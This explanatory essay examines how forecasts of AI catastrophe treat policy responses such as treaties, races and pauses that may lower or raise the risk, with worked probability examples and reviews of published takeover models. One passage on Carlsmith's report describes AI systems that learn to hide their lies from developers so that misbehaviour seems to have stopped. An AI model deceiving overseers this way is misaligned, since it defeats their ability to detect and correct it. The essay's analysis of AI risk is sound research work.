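# How AI catastrophe forecasts represent policy responses that may lower or raise the risk

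## How reactions to AI risk enter a catastrophe forecast

A forecast of AI catastrophe estimates the probability that advanced AI will cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, usually by a stated date. Researchers, AI company staff and professional forecasters publish such estimates, which differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites these figures as evidence for the claim in its title. It argues that no past event resembles AI catastrophe closely enough to supply a base rate, and that no theory is good enough to derive one.

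The same essay contrasts AI with asteroid impacts. Scientists can estimate the frequency of large impacts from the many small ones on record, because the system is purely physical. Much of the uncertainty about AI concerns what people will do. A government may fund safety work or negotiate a treaty if it comes to see AI as dangerous, or start a crash programme if it comes to see AI as the key to military power. These are policy responses, meaning actions a government or AI company takes because it perceives AI as dangerous or strategically decisive. Each one changes the probability the forecaster is trying to estimate.

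In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". That seems right, but a forecaster still needs to give a probability, and it has to include a guess about what those choices will be and how well they will work.

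### From branches to a headline probability

The headline probability is the single overall probability of catastrophe that a forecaster reports, averaged over everything the forecaster is uncertain about. The rule for the averaging is the law of total probability. The forecaster divides the future into branches, each a written-out course of events such as a race or a negotiated pause. The branches must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Each branch gets a weight *w*, the probability that it is the one that happens, and a conditional probability *p*, the chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

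P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights add up to 1.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster assigns a 60% probability to a race, which would have a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 40% probability to restraint, which would have a 10% chance. The headline probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%. This is an average over the two branches. The actual risk in this example is either 30% or 10%, and the forecaster doesn't know which.

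Published conditional probabilities can differ by much more than that. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under five levels of effort to prevent one. The estimates range from 7% under Plan A, the most demanding, to 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Because the estimates differ so much, the probability assigned to each plan affects the overall forecast about as much as any technical judgement about AI.

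Many forecasters never write out the sum. Participants in the 2022 tournament explained their estimates mostly with informal reasoning rather than quantitative models. A forecaster who arrives at "about 5%" this way has included some view of how governments and companies will react, but a reader cannot tell what that view was, and the forecaster may not be able to either.

### Why leaving responses out is also an assumption

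To isolate the part that responses play, a forecaster needs a point of comparison. The no-response baseline is the probability of catastrophe if nobody changes course because of perceived risk. The sign of a response is negative if the response lowers the probability of catastrophe compared with no response, and positive if it raises it. The headline probability is then the baseline plus the average effect of responses:

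headline = baseline + average effect

If the baseline risk in the invented example is 20%, the race raises it by 10 percentage points and restraint lowers it by 10. With a 60% chance of the race and a 40% chance of restraint, the average effect is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 points, which gives the overall forecast of 22% above. If the two are equally likely, their effects cancel and the forecast is 20%. If restraint has the 60% chance instead, the forecast falls to 18%.

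A forecaster who ignores responses and reports 20% as the headline probability therefore assumes that their average effect is zero. That assumption may be correct, but it needs an argument as much as +2 or −5 percentage points would. The forecaster can avoid it by presenting the 20% as a conditional probability, the risk if nobody reacts. This figure is useful for showing how much a response might change the risk, but a reader who takes it for the headline probability will be wrong by the average effect of responses.

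Modellers can also fix the direction of the effect without discussing it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model multiplies the 20% baseline by a "policy factor" between 0.5 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average factor is 0.75, so the headline forecast is 15%. Because the factor is never above 1, no run of the model can put the risk above the baseline. Such a model is one-sided, meaning that its structure or parameter ranges only let responses reduce risk or leave it unchanged. Modellers can instead let the factor fall on either side of 1, which gives a two-sided distribution, or write out harmful and helpful responses as separate branches, as the scenario forecasts AI 2027 and AI 2040 do with race and restraint.

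### Which response happens, and what it does

The phrase "we don't know how policy will turn out" covers uncertainty about which response will happen and about how that response will affect the risk. Forecasters often give a single number for both, and readers can't tell from that number alone which one the forecaster had in mind.

Two forecasters who report the same risk of AI catastrophe may revise it differently after the same news. In a hypothetical case, both report 15%. The first thinks governments have an even chance of signing an agreement on AI, and is sure that an agreement would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. The second is sure that governments will sign, but thinks the agreement is equally likely to cut the risk to 5% or raise it to 25%. If governments sign, the first forecaster drops to 10%, while the second stays at 15%, having already expected them to sign. If strong evidence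 later shows that the agreement is working as its supporters hoped, the second drops to 5% and the first has no reason to change.

The two questions also require different evidence. Votes, summits and statements by heads of government help forecasters estimate the branch weights. They provide little evidence about the effect of a policy response, which depends on whether safety researchers can use extra time and whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run.

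Uncertainty about policy responses is not independent of uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, because responses depend on perceived danger, which has some connection with real danger. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant US safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely until major incidents occur. If so, governments will tend to act in worlds where AI has already behaved alarmingly. Catastrophe could then be more likely in worlds with a treaty than in worlds without one, even if the treaty lowers the risk in every world where governments sign it.

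Looking back at his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes changes in a risk from changes in what we know about it, using climate change as the example. Humanity lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what business as usual would have produced. Scientists also found evidence that temperatures would respond less to emissions than many had feared, which meant the risk had been lower all along. Only the first kind of change bears on whether a response raises or lowers risk. The difference in risk between a forecast's "pause" and "no pause" branches mixes both kinds, so to isolate the effect of the pause, a forecaster has to ask what the pause branch would have looked like without it.

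### How a response can lower or raise the risk

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list factors that worsen and reduce the risk from advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, and favour an internationally enforced halt to frontier development. Several of the mechanisms below are on their list. A response can lower the risk in these ways:

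- Slower development gives researchers time, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger.
- Oversight, for example by outside evaluators with the access of an employee, can catch an unsafe model or a broken commitment early.
- Coordination lets rivals slow down together, so that none of them loses its position by being careful.

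And it can raise the risk in these:

- Racing leaves developers less room to be cautious, to do alignment research or to notice warning signs.
- Secrecy around a national programme keeps outside experts from spotting its mistakes and leaves rivals to imagine how far ahead it is.
- A pause can collapse after chips and know-how have accumulated, so that developers restart in a hurry.
- Conflict can follow if countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects and one of them carries out the threat.

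A single response can have several of these effects at once, some raising the risk and others lowering it. Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios for the geopolitical response to AI on their risk of four kinds of catastrophe. "Light-Touch", in which private companies develop AI with little government intervention, is most like the present and so is the closest to a no-response baseline.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
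|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Compared with Light-Touch, a US government project to build advanced AI first makes misuse by terrorists or rogue states less likely, but makes war and authoritarian lock-in more likely. Mutual threats of sabotage lower the risk of losing control of AI but raise the risk of war. Whether a response raises or lowers the forecast risk can therefore depend on what the forecaster counts as a catastrophe. Two forecasters who agree on the facts could disagree about the same policy if one forecasts only AI takeover and the other includes great-power war.

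The ratings are the judgement of the two researchers, who favour one of the four scenarios. They rated each scenario on the assumption that it comes about. A separate list of drawbacks includes that a halt would be "difficult to implement", but this does not worsen the halt's ratings. The table gives rough conditional probabilities but no branch weights.

### Two disputed responses from late 2026

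On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), warned of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine while staying out of the hands of bad actors.

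Perceived danger prompted Burnham's call for global action quite directly. He was citing a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's central judgement that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, and the institute's admission that it remains "highly uncertain".

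Whether a compact comes about depends heavily on the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs both countries on board. In September, President Donald Trump played down the need to check AI development and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Amodei, however, credits the White House with steps since then towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A forecaster might reasonably give a modest weight to a compact with real American participation and a larger one to a statement of principles.

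Whether a compact would lower or raise the risk is a separate question. Its supporters argue that it would lower the risk through oversight and coordination. The argument that it would raise the risk depends on who builds powerful AI first. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports a warning from David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", that overregulation could make the United States lose a lead over China of six to nine months. Losing that lead would raise the risk of catastrophe only if the world is less safe when China gets there first. Amodei, who wants slower development, opposes an outright pause on a similar premise. None of the four British guardrails, as the Prime Minister's Office words them, limits the pace of development, so the objection has less force against the compact than it would against a pause. Trump goes further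 and treats racing itself, which is usually thought to raise the risk, as a way to lower it, since he said that winning would help to address the risks.

Anthropic's own response is smaller and is disputed for a different reason. The company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, and the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the wait will have almost no effect, not that it will do harm. He had earlier compared Amodei's call for a slowdown to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who brakes from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe course is to stop. After seeing the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. Because Anthropic has already committed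 to the wait, a forecaster's uncertainty is nearly all about its effect rather than whether it will happen.

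## Giving a response a distribution that covers both help and harm

A forecaster who cannot tell whether a treaty or a national AI programme would make the world safer can express that uncertainty by giving the response a two-sided distribution. Sometimes this leaves the headline probability unchanged and only makes the forecast less certain, but often it also changes the headline probability. A worked example shows when. The numbers in the example and its variations are illustrative.

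### A response that halves or doubles the odds

Let the no-response baseline be 20%. The odds of catastrophe, meaning its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose that a response will either halve these odds or double them. Dividing odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability:

- Halved odds of 0.125 give 0.125/1.125 = 11.1%.
- Doubled odds of 0.5 give 0.5/1.5 = 33.3%.

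Weighting the possible results by their chances gives the headline.

| What the forecaster believes about the response | Headline probability |
|---|---|
| 60% chance it halves the odds, 40% chance it doubles them | 20.0% |
| 60% chance it halves the odds, 40% chance it does nothing | 14.7% |
| Even chances that it halves or doubles the odds | 22.2% |

In the first row, the response has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 8.9 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 13.3. These effects cancel out on average, so the headline risk stays at the baseline even though the response is more likely to help than to harm. The break-even probability of harm in this example is therefore 40%.

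The second row comes from a one-sided model, in which the response fails 40% of the time and failure has no effect on the risk. If the response would in fact double the odds in those cases, the forecast of 14.7% is 5.3 points too low, more than a quarter of the correct figure. The mistake is easy to make because discounting a benefit for possible failure feels prudent.

The forecast can be useful even if the probability of harm is inexact. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from help to harm raises the headline forecast by 2.2 points. A chance of harm between 30% and 50% therefore gives a forecast between 17.8% and 22.2%, which is well above the one-sided answer.

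### Why even chances do not cancel out

Halving and doubling the odds are equal and opposite changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Halving subtracts 0.69 and doubling adds 0.69, whatever the baseline. But a headline forecast is an average of probabilities, and equal steps in log-odds are not generally equal steps in probability.

If x is the log-odds, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Plotted against x, this is an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p), which is 0.10 at a probability of 11%, 0.16 at 20% and peaks at 0.25 at 50%. Below 50% the curve is convex (it gets steeper as it rises), so a step up in log-odds changes the probability more than an equal step down. Above 50% it is concave, and the step down changes the probability more. A response that is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds by the same amount therefore raises the expected probability if the baseline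 is below 50% and lowers it if the baseline is above 50%.

| Baseline | Odds halved | Odds doubled | Headline at even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 97.4% | 94.0% |

For small shifts that average zero in log-odds, the change in the headline is roughly

½ σ² p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

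where p is the baseline and σ is the standard deviation of the shift. With a baseline of 20% and σ = 0.69, the formula gives 2.3 points, close to the exact 2.2. The factor (1 − 2p) is what reverses the direction at one half.

The change grows with the square of σ, so it is small for weak responses and large for strong ones. A response that is equally likely to quarter the odds or quadruple them would take the 20% baseline to 5.9% or 50%, which average to a headline forecast of 27.9%. On this scale, a forecaster who expects governments to react drastically, but has no idea whether they will lower or raise the risk, should give a forecast noticeably higher than the baseline.

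### The same response on the hazard scale

Forecasters can measure a response's effect by how much it changes the hazard, rather than the odds. The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. Adding up the hazard over the forecast period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 20% baseline probability corresponds to H ≈ 0.223.

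Halving H gives a probability of 10.6%, and doubling it gives 36%. With a 60% chance of help and a 40% chance of harm, the headline probability is 20.7%, so the response that had no net effect on the odds scale slightly raises the risk on the H scale. With even chances of help and harm, the headline probability is 23.3%.

The direction again depends on the baseline, but the turning point is different. The slope of the probability curve against the logarithm of H is He^(−H), which rises until H = 1 and then falls. For small shifts, the turning point is therefore a baseline of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For a full halving or doubling, it is slightly lower, at 61.8%. When the baseline is between 50% and the turning point, an uncertain response raises the forecast probability on one scale and lowers it on the other, as the middle row shows.

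| Baseline | Headline if the response halves or doubles the odds | Headline if it halves or doubles the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| 55% | 54.4% | 56.3% |
| 80% | 77.8% | 75.6% |

Other distributions for the response's effect give different headline probabilities. If the response is equally likely to raise or lower the probability by 10 percentage points, the headline stays at exactly 20%. If it is equally likely to raise or lower the cumulative hazard H by 0.1, the headline falls slightly, to 19.6%, because probability is concave in H itself at every baseline.

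A phrase such as "equally likely to help or harm by the same amount" has no definite meaning until the forecaster names a scale, and the choice of scale is a claim about how catastrophe happens. Multiplying the hazard suits a danger that is present throughout a period, such as misuse of widely available models, when the response changes how often an attempt succeeds. Adding to the hazard suits a response that creates or removes a separate danger, as when threats of sabotage bring a new risk of war. The odds scale fits better when catastrophe depends on one event, such as whether the first AI system able to escape human control has the goals its developers intended, and the response shifts the balance of many factors that decide it. A forecaster who has no view about the mechanism should try more than one scale and report whether the answer changes.

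### What a wider range means for a one-off event

Advanced AI will either cause a catastrophe by the stated date or not, so a coherent forecaster has one headline probability, which already includes the uncertainty about the response. In the 60/40 case on the odds scale, this probability is 20%, the same as if the response were certain to do nothing. The forecaster should therefore accept the same bets on catastrophe in both cases.

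The difference is in how the forecast could change later. Once it becomes clear how the response has turned out, the forecaster will change the forecast to 11.1% or 33.3%. An interval around the 20% should describe these two values. Their average, weighted by their probabilities, must equal today's 20%, because a forecaster who expected to end up higher should already have raised the forecast.

In practice, the evidence will be less conclusive. Suppose an inspection gives a good report 80% of the time if the response is helping and 20% of the time if it is harming. A good report would lower the forecast to 14.3%, and a bad one would raise it to 27.3%. The spread is narrower than before because the report leaves some doubt about whether the response is helping or harming. If nobody can observe a response's effects, it produces no spread in later forecasts.

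Even knowing for certain whether the response helped or harmed would remove little of the uncertainty about the catastrophe. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance expects a score of 0.160. Knowing the response's effect would improve the expected score only to 0.148, so about 93% of the uncertainty, measured this way, would remain.

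This knowledge can be far more useful to a government than to a forecaster, because a government can act on it. If officials could spot a harmful response in time and undo it completely, the risk in those cases would return to 20% and the headline figure would be 14.7%. The one-sided model gives the same figure, so it would be correct in this case. A modeller could defend leaving harm out by arguing that harmful responses can be detected and reversed. That argument would have to be about the particular response, because an arms race is harder to call off once a rival has joined than a reporting rule is to repeal.

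### Responses that are strongest where danger is greatest

So far the baseline has been a single number, but a forecaster is usually unsure how dangerous AI is as well. If B is the risk without a response, which varies from one possible world to another, and F is the factor by which the response multiplies it, the headline is

average of B × F = (average of B) × (average of F) + covariance of B and F

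The covariance between B and F is negative when responses reduce risk most in the worlds where the risk is greatest. A model that draws B and F independently sets their covariance to zero.

For example, suppose two worlds are equally likely and have baseline risks of 5% and 35%, so the average is again 20%. A response halves the risk in half of all cases and does nothing in the rest, so the average factor is 0.75.

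| When the response halves the risk | Headline probability |
|---|---|
| Only in the dangerous world | 11.25% |
| Half the time in each world | 15% |
| Only in the safe world | 18.75% |

Garekar's judgement that serious US legislation will require major incidents first points towards the first row, provided that the incidents happen early enough and mainly in dangerous worlds. The same link between danger and response can also raise the headline figure. If danger sets off a race that increases the risk by half in the dangerous world and has no effect in the safe one, the headline figure is 28.75%, compared with 25% in a model that draws danger and response independently.

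The covariance between danger and the response's effect changes the headline forecast only if the average signed effect varies with danger. Suppose the response is equally likely to cut the risk by half or raise it by half in the dangerous world, and does nothing in the safe world. Its effect is larger in the dangerous world, but the average signed effect is zero in both worlds. The covariance is therefore zero, and the headline stays at 20% while the spread of later forecasts grows.

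Economists have a formal precedent for this in the theory of stabilisation policy, which tries to smooth out booms and slumps. The economist Milton Friedman set out the condition under which such a policy does harm in "The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability", an essay that the Future of Freedom Foundation dates to 1951 and that Friedman included in a 1953 collection. Let X be the deviation of national income from its normal level without the policy, and Y the change in income that the policy causes. The variance of income with the policy is

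σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2ρσ_Xσ_Y

where ρ is the correlation between the two. The policy makes income steadier only if ρ is below −σ_Y/(2σ_X). A policy as large as the disturbances it is meant to offset needs a correlation below −0.5, and one whose timing is unrelated to them makes income less stable however good its intentions. Friedman doubted that governments could meet the condition, because policy acts after long and variable delays.

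Friedman's condition also applies to catastrophe forecasts. Let X be the variation in danger between worlds and Y the effect of the response, both in log-odds, and suppose Y averages zero. When the risk is below one half, the curve that converts log-odds to probability is convex, so more variation in X + Y raises the headline forecast. To a good approximation, the response then lowers the headline forecast only if it meets Friedman's condition. Above one half, the conclusion reverses.

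In an illustrative case, two equally likely worlds have risks of 11.1% and 33.3%, which average 22.2%, and a response either halves or doubles the odds of catastrophe in each. If it halves the odds in the more dangerous world and doubles them in the safer one, perhaps because a false alarm there starts a needless race, both worlds end up at 20%. If halving and doubling are equally likely in each world, the average risk rises to 24.0%. The response has to follow the first pattern about 72% of the time to leave the average unchanged.

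### How strong an uncertain response should be

Friedman's condition concerns timing and size. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that when a policy's effect is uncertain, the best policy differs significantly from the best one under certainty. The Bank of England article *Monetary policy and uncertainty* describes Brainard's paper as the first and most influential analysis of this problem.

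In the simplest version, a policymaker wants to close a gap G, for example between actual and desired output. A policy of size P moves the outcome by aP, where the multiplier a has mean m and variance s². If the policymaker knew that a was equal to m, the right size would be G/m. When a is uncertain, the size that minimises the expected squared miss is

P = mG/(m² + s²)

This is smaller than G/m by a factor of 1 + s²/m². A larger policy closes more of the gap on average, but it also magnifies the error if the multiplier differs from what the policymaker expected. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the result to decisions made over time and finds that gradual adjustment is best.

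The reduction is severe when the sign of a is uncertain. If a is +1 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 40%, its mean is 0.2 and its variance is 0.96. The best policy is then 4% as large as it would be if a were known to equal 0.2.

Brainard's policymaker dislikes large misses in either direction, but someone minimising the probability of catastrophe does not object to variance itself. A weaker response can still give them a lower expected probability of catastrophe, because probability is a curved function of log-odds. The illustrative figures below apply the 60/40 response at different strengths, where half strength means half the shift in log-odds.

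| Strength of the response | Headline from a 20% baseline | Headline from an 80% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| Half | 19.5% | 78.3% |
| Full | 20.0% | 75.6% |
| Double | 23.5% | 67.6% |

With a baseline risk of 20%, a response at about half strength is slightly better than either doing nothing or responding at full strength. At 80%, the strongest response in the table gives the lowest risk. This may partly explain why people who think catastrophe is very likely are willing to support drastic policies that others regard as reckless. The two groups could still agree completely about the chance that a policy will backfire.

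### Backfire in Rethink Priorities' model

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in which projects intended to reduce the risk of extinction can increase it. The model estimates how much good $1,000 does in global health, animal welfare or the reduction of existential risk. Its output is a measure of welfare rather than a probability of catastrophe, but calculating that measure for existential risk projects requires representing how they change the risk.

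Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, breaks that effect into the probability that a project changes the risk at all, the probabilities that a change is a reduction or an increase, and how large the reduction or increase would be. The software randomly draws values for these quantities in each simulated run. In most runs the project makes no difference, because extinction happens or doesn't happen regardless. In some it prevents an extinction, and in a few it causes one. Rethink Priorities says it could have discounted every result by the chance of failure, but chose to simulate failures and harms separately so that users could see them.

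The 2023 default settings for a very large project on AI misalignment, with a budget of at least $8 billion, gave it a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it did have an effect, there was a 70% chance that it would reduce the risk and a 30% chance that it would increase it, with an increase 30% as large as a reduction. Counting a reduction as 1, the average effect is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61, about 13% less than the 0.70 it would be if the harmful cases had done nothing. Because the harms are assumed to be so small, the chance of an increase would have to rise from 30% to about 77% before the project stopped being beneficial on average.

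In replies to readers of Shiller (2023), *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, the organisation's staff recommended putting "very little trust" in the model's default values, which they had been unable to agree on. In one reply, staff wrote that the AI project could plausibly be given a somewhat higher chance of having an effect and a lower chance of that effect being good, since a few billion dollars would probably make some difference, for better or worse.

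Clatterbuck presents a separate set of scenarios by Laura Duffy, also of Rethink Priorities, in which the probability of backfire matters more. In two scenarios that differ only in the chance that an effect is good, raising that chance from 55% to 90% increases the expected reduction in risk per billion dollars from 0.8 to 1.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Clatterbuck concludes that projects with very large expected reductions can tolerate a decent chance of backfire, but that this chance becomes extremely important for more realistic projects.

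When the 2023 model covers a long future with 150,000 simulated runs, the average value of an existential-risk project swings between positive and negative each time a user reruns the model. It settles down only after billions of simulated runs. The swings are sampling noise, not evidence about whether the project helps. So few simulated runs contain an extinction that the project caused or prevented that the average depends on a handful of them. A forecaster can avoid the problem by averaging the probabilities directly, as in the worked example.

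The model also draws its parameters independently, which Rethink Priorities lists as a limitation. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, and so had more to lose, their expected value could become "massively negative". The same covariance term applies here, with the value of the future in place of the danger.

Rethink Priorities uses a successor model from 2026 to direct its Cross-Cause Fund, and *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* describes how the model is used to score each charity fund under eight attitudes to risk. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an AI safety fund a score of 1.1 × 10³⁰ for a risk-neutral donor who values future generations. If the donor distrusts the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes and gives them little or no weight, the score becomes −2.7 × 10³¹, about 25 times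 as large in magnitude. The positive score must therefore be the small difference between a huge benefit in a few runs and a nearly equal harm in the others. The biosecurity fund's score also becomes negative, but its magnitude falls to less than a twentieth of the original.

Some of these attitudes would distort a forecast. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes one that multiplies every harmful outcome by five. In the 60/40 example, this would make the response look very harmful, although the probability of catastrophe is 20% with or without it. A donor or a government may reasonably weigh harms more heavily than benefits when deciding what to do, but if a forecaster does so when calculating the headline figure, that figure is no longer a probability.

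The post *Quotes*, which collects recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can weigh these effects against the benefits precisely enough to call a project good or bad on average without making an arbitrary choice. Some of the effects are still undiscovered, which makes this harder. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, donors who share this doubt can set a "cluelessness" factor to zero in the 2026 model, which leaves out the effects in any period where the donor considers guesses about their sign arbitrary. The donor can then give the money to something else, but a forecaster who has to publish a headline figure cannot leave an effect out without setting it to zero. It would be more honest to publish two headline figures, one for the lowest and one for the highest probability of harm that the forecaster cannot rule out.

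## Forecasts in which a response can only lower the risk

Three published models of AI catastrophe include attempts to prevent it by stopping AI systems that misbehave, banning dangerous research or paying for safety work. In each model the attempt can succeed or fail, but there is no separate term for an attempt that raises the risk. In two of the models, a chain of six premises and a set of four safety layers, whoever supplies the probabilities can still adjust them to account for that possibility. The third, an economic model of safety spending, has an equation that rules it out.

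### A chain of six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that nobody can control. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of six premises. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the product is the probability that all six hold.

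| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
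| 5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He warned readers to treat the numbers as tentative. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

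Policy responses enter mainly at premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith discusses them as "correction", which means noticing that an AI system is seeking power and stopping it. He expected plenty of warning shots, incidents in which people catch weaker systems misbehaving, before any failure on the scale of premise 4. That premise can therefore be true only if people have responded inadequately. At premise 5, people have another chance to respond. Companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and governments might ban whole classes of automated system after a frightening enough failure.

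By a rough calculation, the total would be 19.8% if both premises were certain, so the doubts about them cut the forecast to about a quarter of that. Not all of the cut comes from policy responses, since Carlsmith also thought the AI systems might be too limited to do so much damage.

The report discusses ways a response could make things worse, although the word "correction" suggests that a response either works or doesn't. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect, and Carlsmith worried that a drop in visible misbehaviour could make it falsely appear that earlier problems had gone away. He also expected careless developers to put pressure on careful ones to deploy risky systems, and counted this in favour of premise 4. Discussing humanity's record of holding back from technologies, he remarked that nuclear accidents had contributed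 to cutbacks in nuclear power that were "plausibly net-harmful". An overreaction of that kind has no premise of its own, so any weight he gave it is included in the 65% and the 40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing the change doesn't give new values for the premises, so readers cannot tell whether he had become more pessimistic about correction or about something else. Higher probabilities for premises 4 and 5 alone could explain the increase. Their joint probability in the original estimate is 26%. Raising them to 80% and 65%, for example, would double that to 52% and bring the total to 10.3%.

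Other readers of the report disagreed about remedies in both directions. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, later revised to about 4%. Shah attributed the difference mainly to greater optimism about possible remedies, but noted that it was small relative to the overall uncertainty. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the premises frame the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when the goal should be to make catastrophe extremely unlikely, and that this framing may bias estimates downwards. The premises' framing counts a response that contains one dangerous system as a success, even though it may only delay a catastrophe.

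The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project later turned the six premises into an interactive model in the Analytica software. Users can enter their own probabilities or use those of researchers who had reviewed the original report. The reviewers' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 9.15%. The model also fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers, and about a tenth of that distribution lies above 17%.

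Users can also widen the uncertainty around the original six numbers. Doing so lowers the median output from 5% to about 0.75%, but the headline probability is the mean, which barely changes because the model treats the six uncertainties as independent.

The Analytica model has no separate input for how governments react. Premises 4 and 5 include warning shots and the reactions to them, which also appear among the model's "outside view" considerations, or general reasons to trust or distrust arguments of this type. One of these is sleepwalk bias, the tendency to predict disasters as if nobody would act on the warnings. The model's builders give the example of the Cold War, in which bitter rivals avoided nuclear war. Correcting for sleepwalk bias lowers the forecast, which is reasonable if the forecaster had left responses out. But the builders describe only responses that help. People who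 take a warning seriously may also start an AI race, and a forecaster who had left that out should raise the forecast.

### A ban as one layer of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might survive. These three philosophers describe four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
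- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that do have that goal.

The stories act as layers of protection, as in the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, where a hazard causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so

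P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T, C fail) × P(O fails | T, C, A fail)

where the letters stand for the four stories in order. Doom here covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice, over a period of a few thousand years. That is a much longer horizon than Carlsmith's, so the two sets of totals are not comparable.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the product for several imaginary forecasters. The first four columns of numbers each give the chance that one layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

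| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

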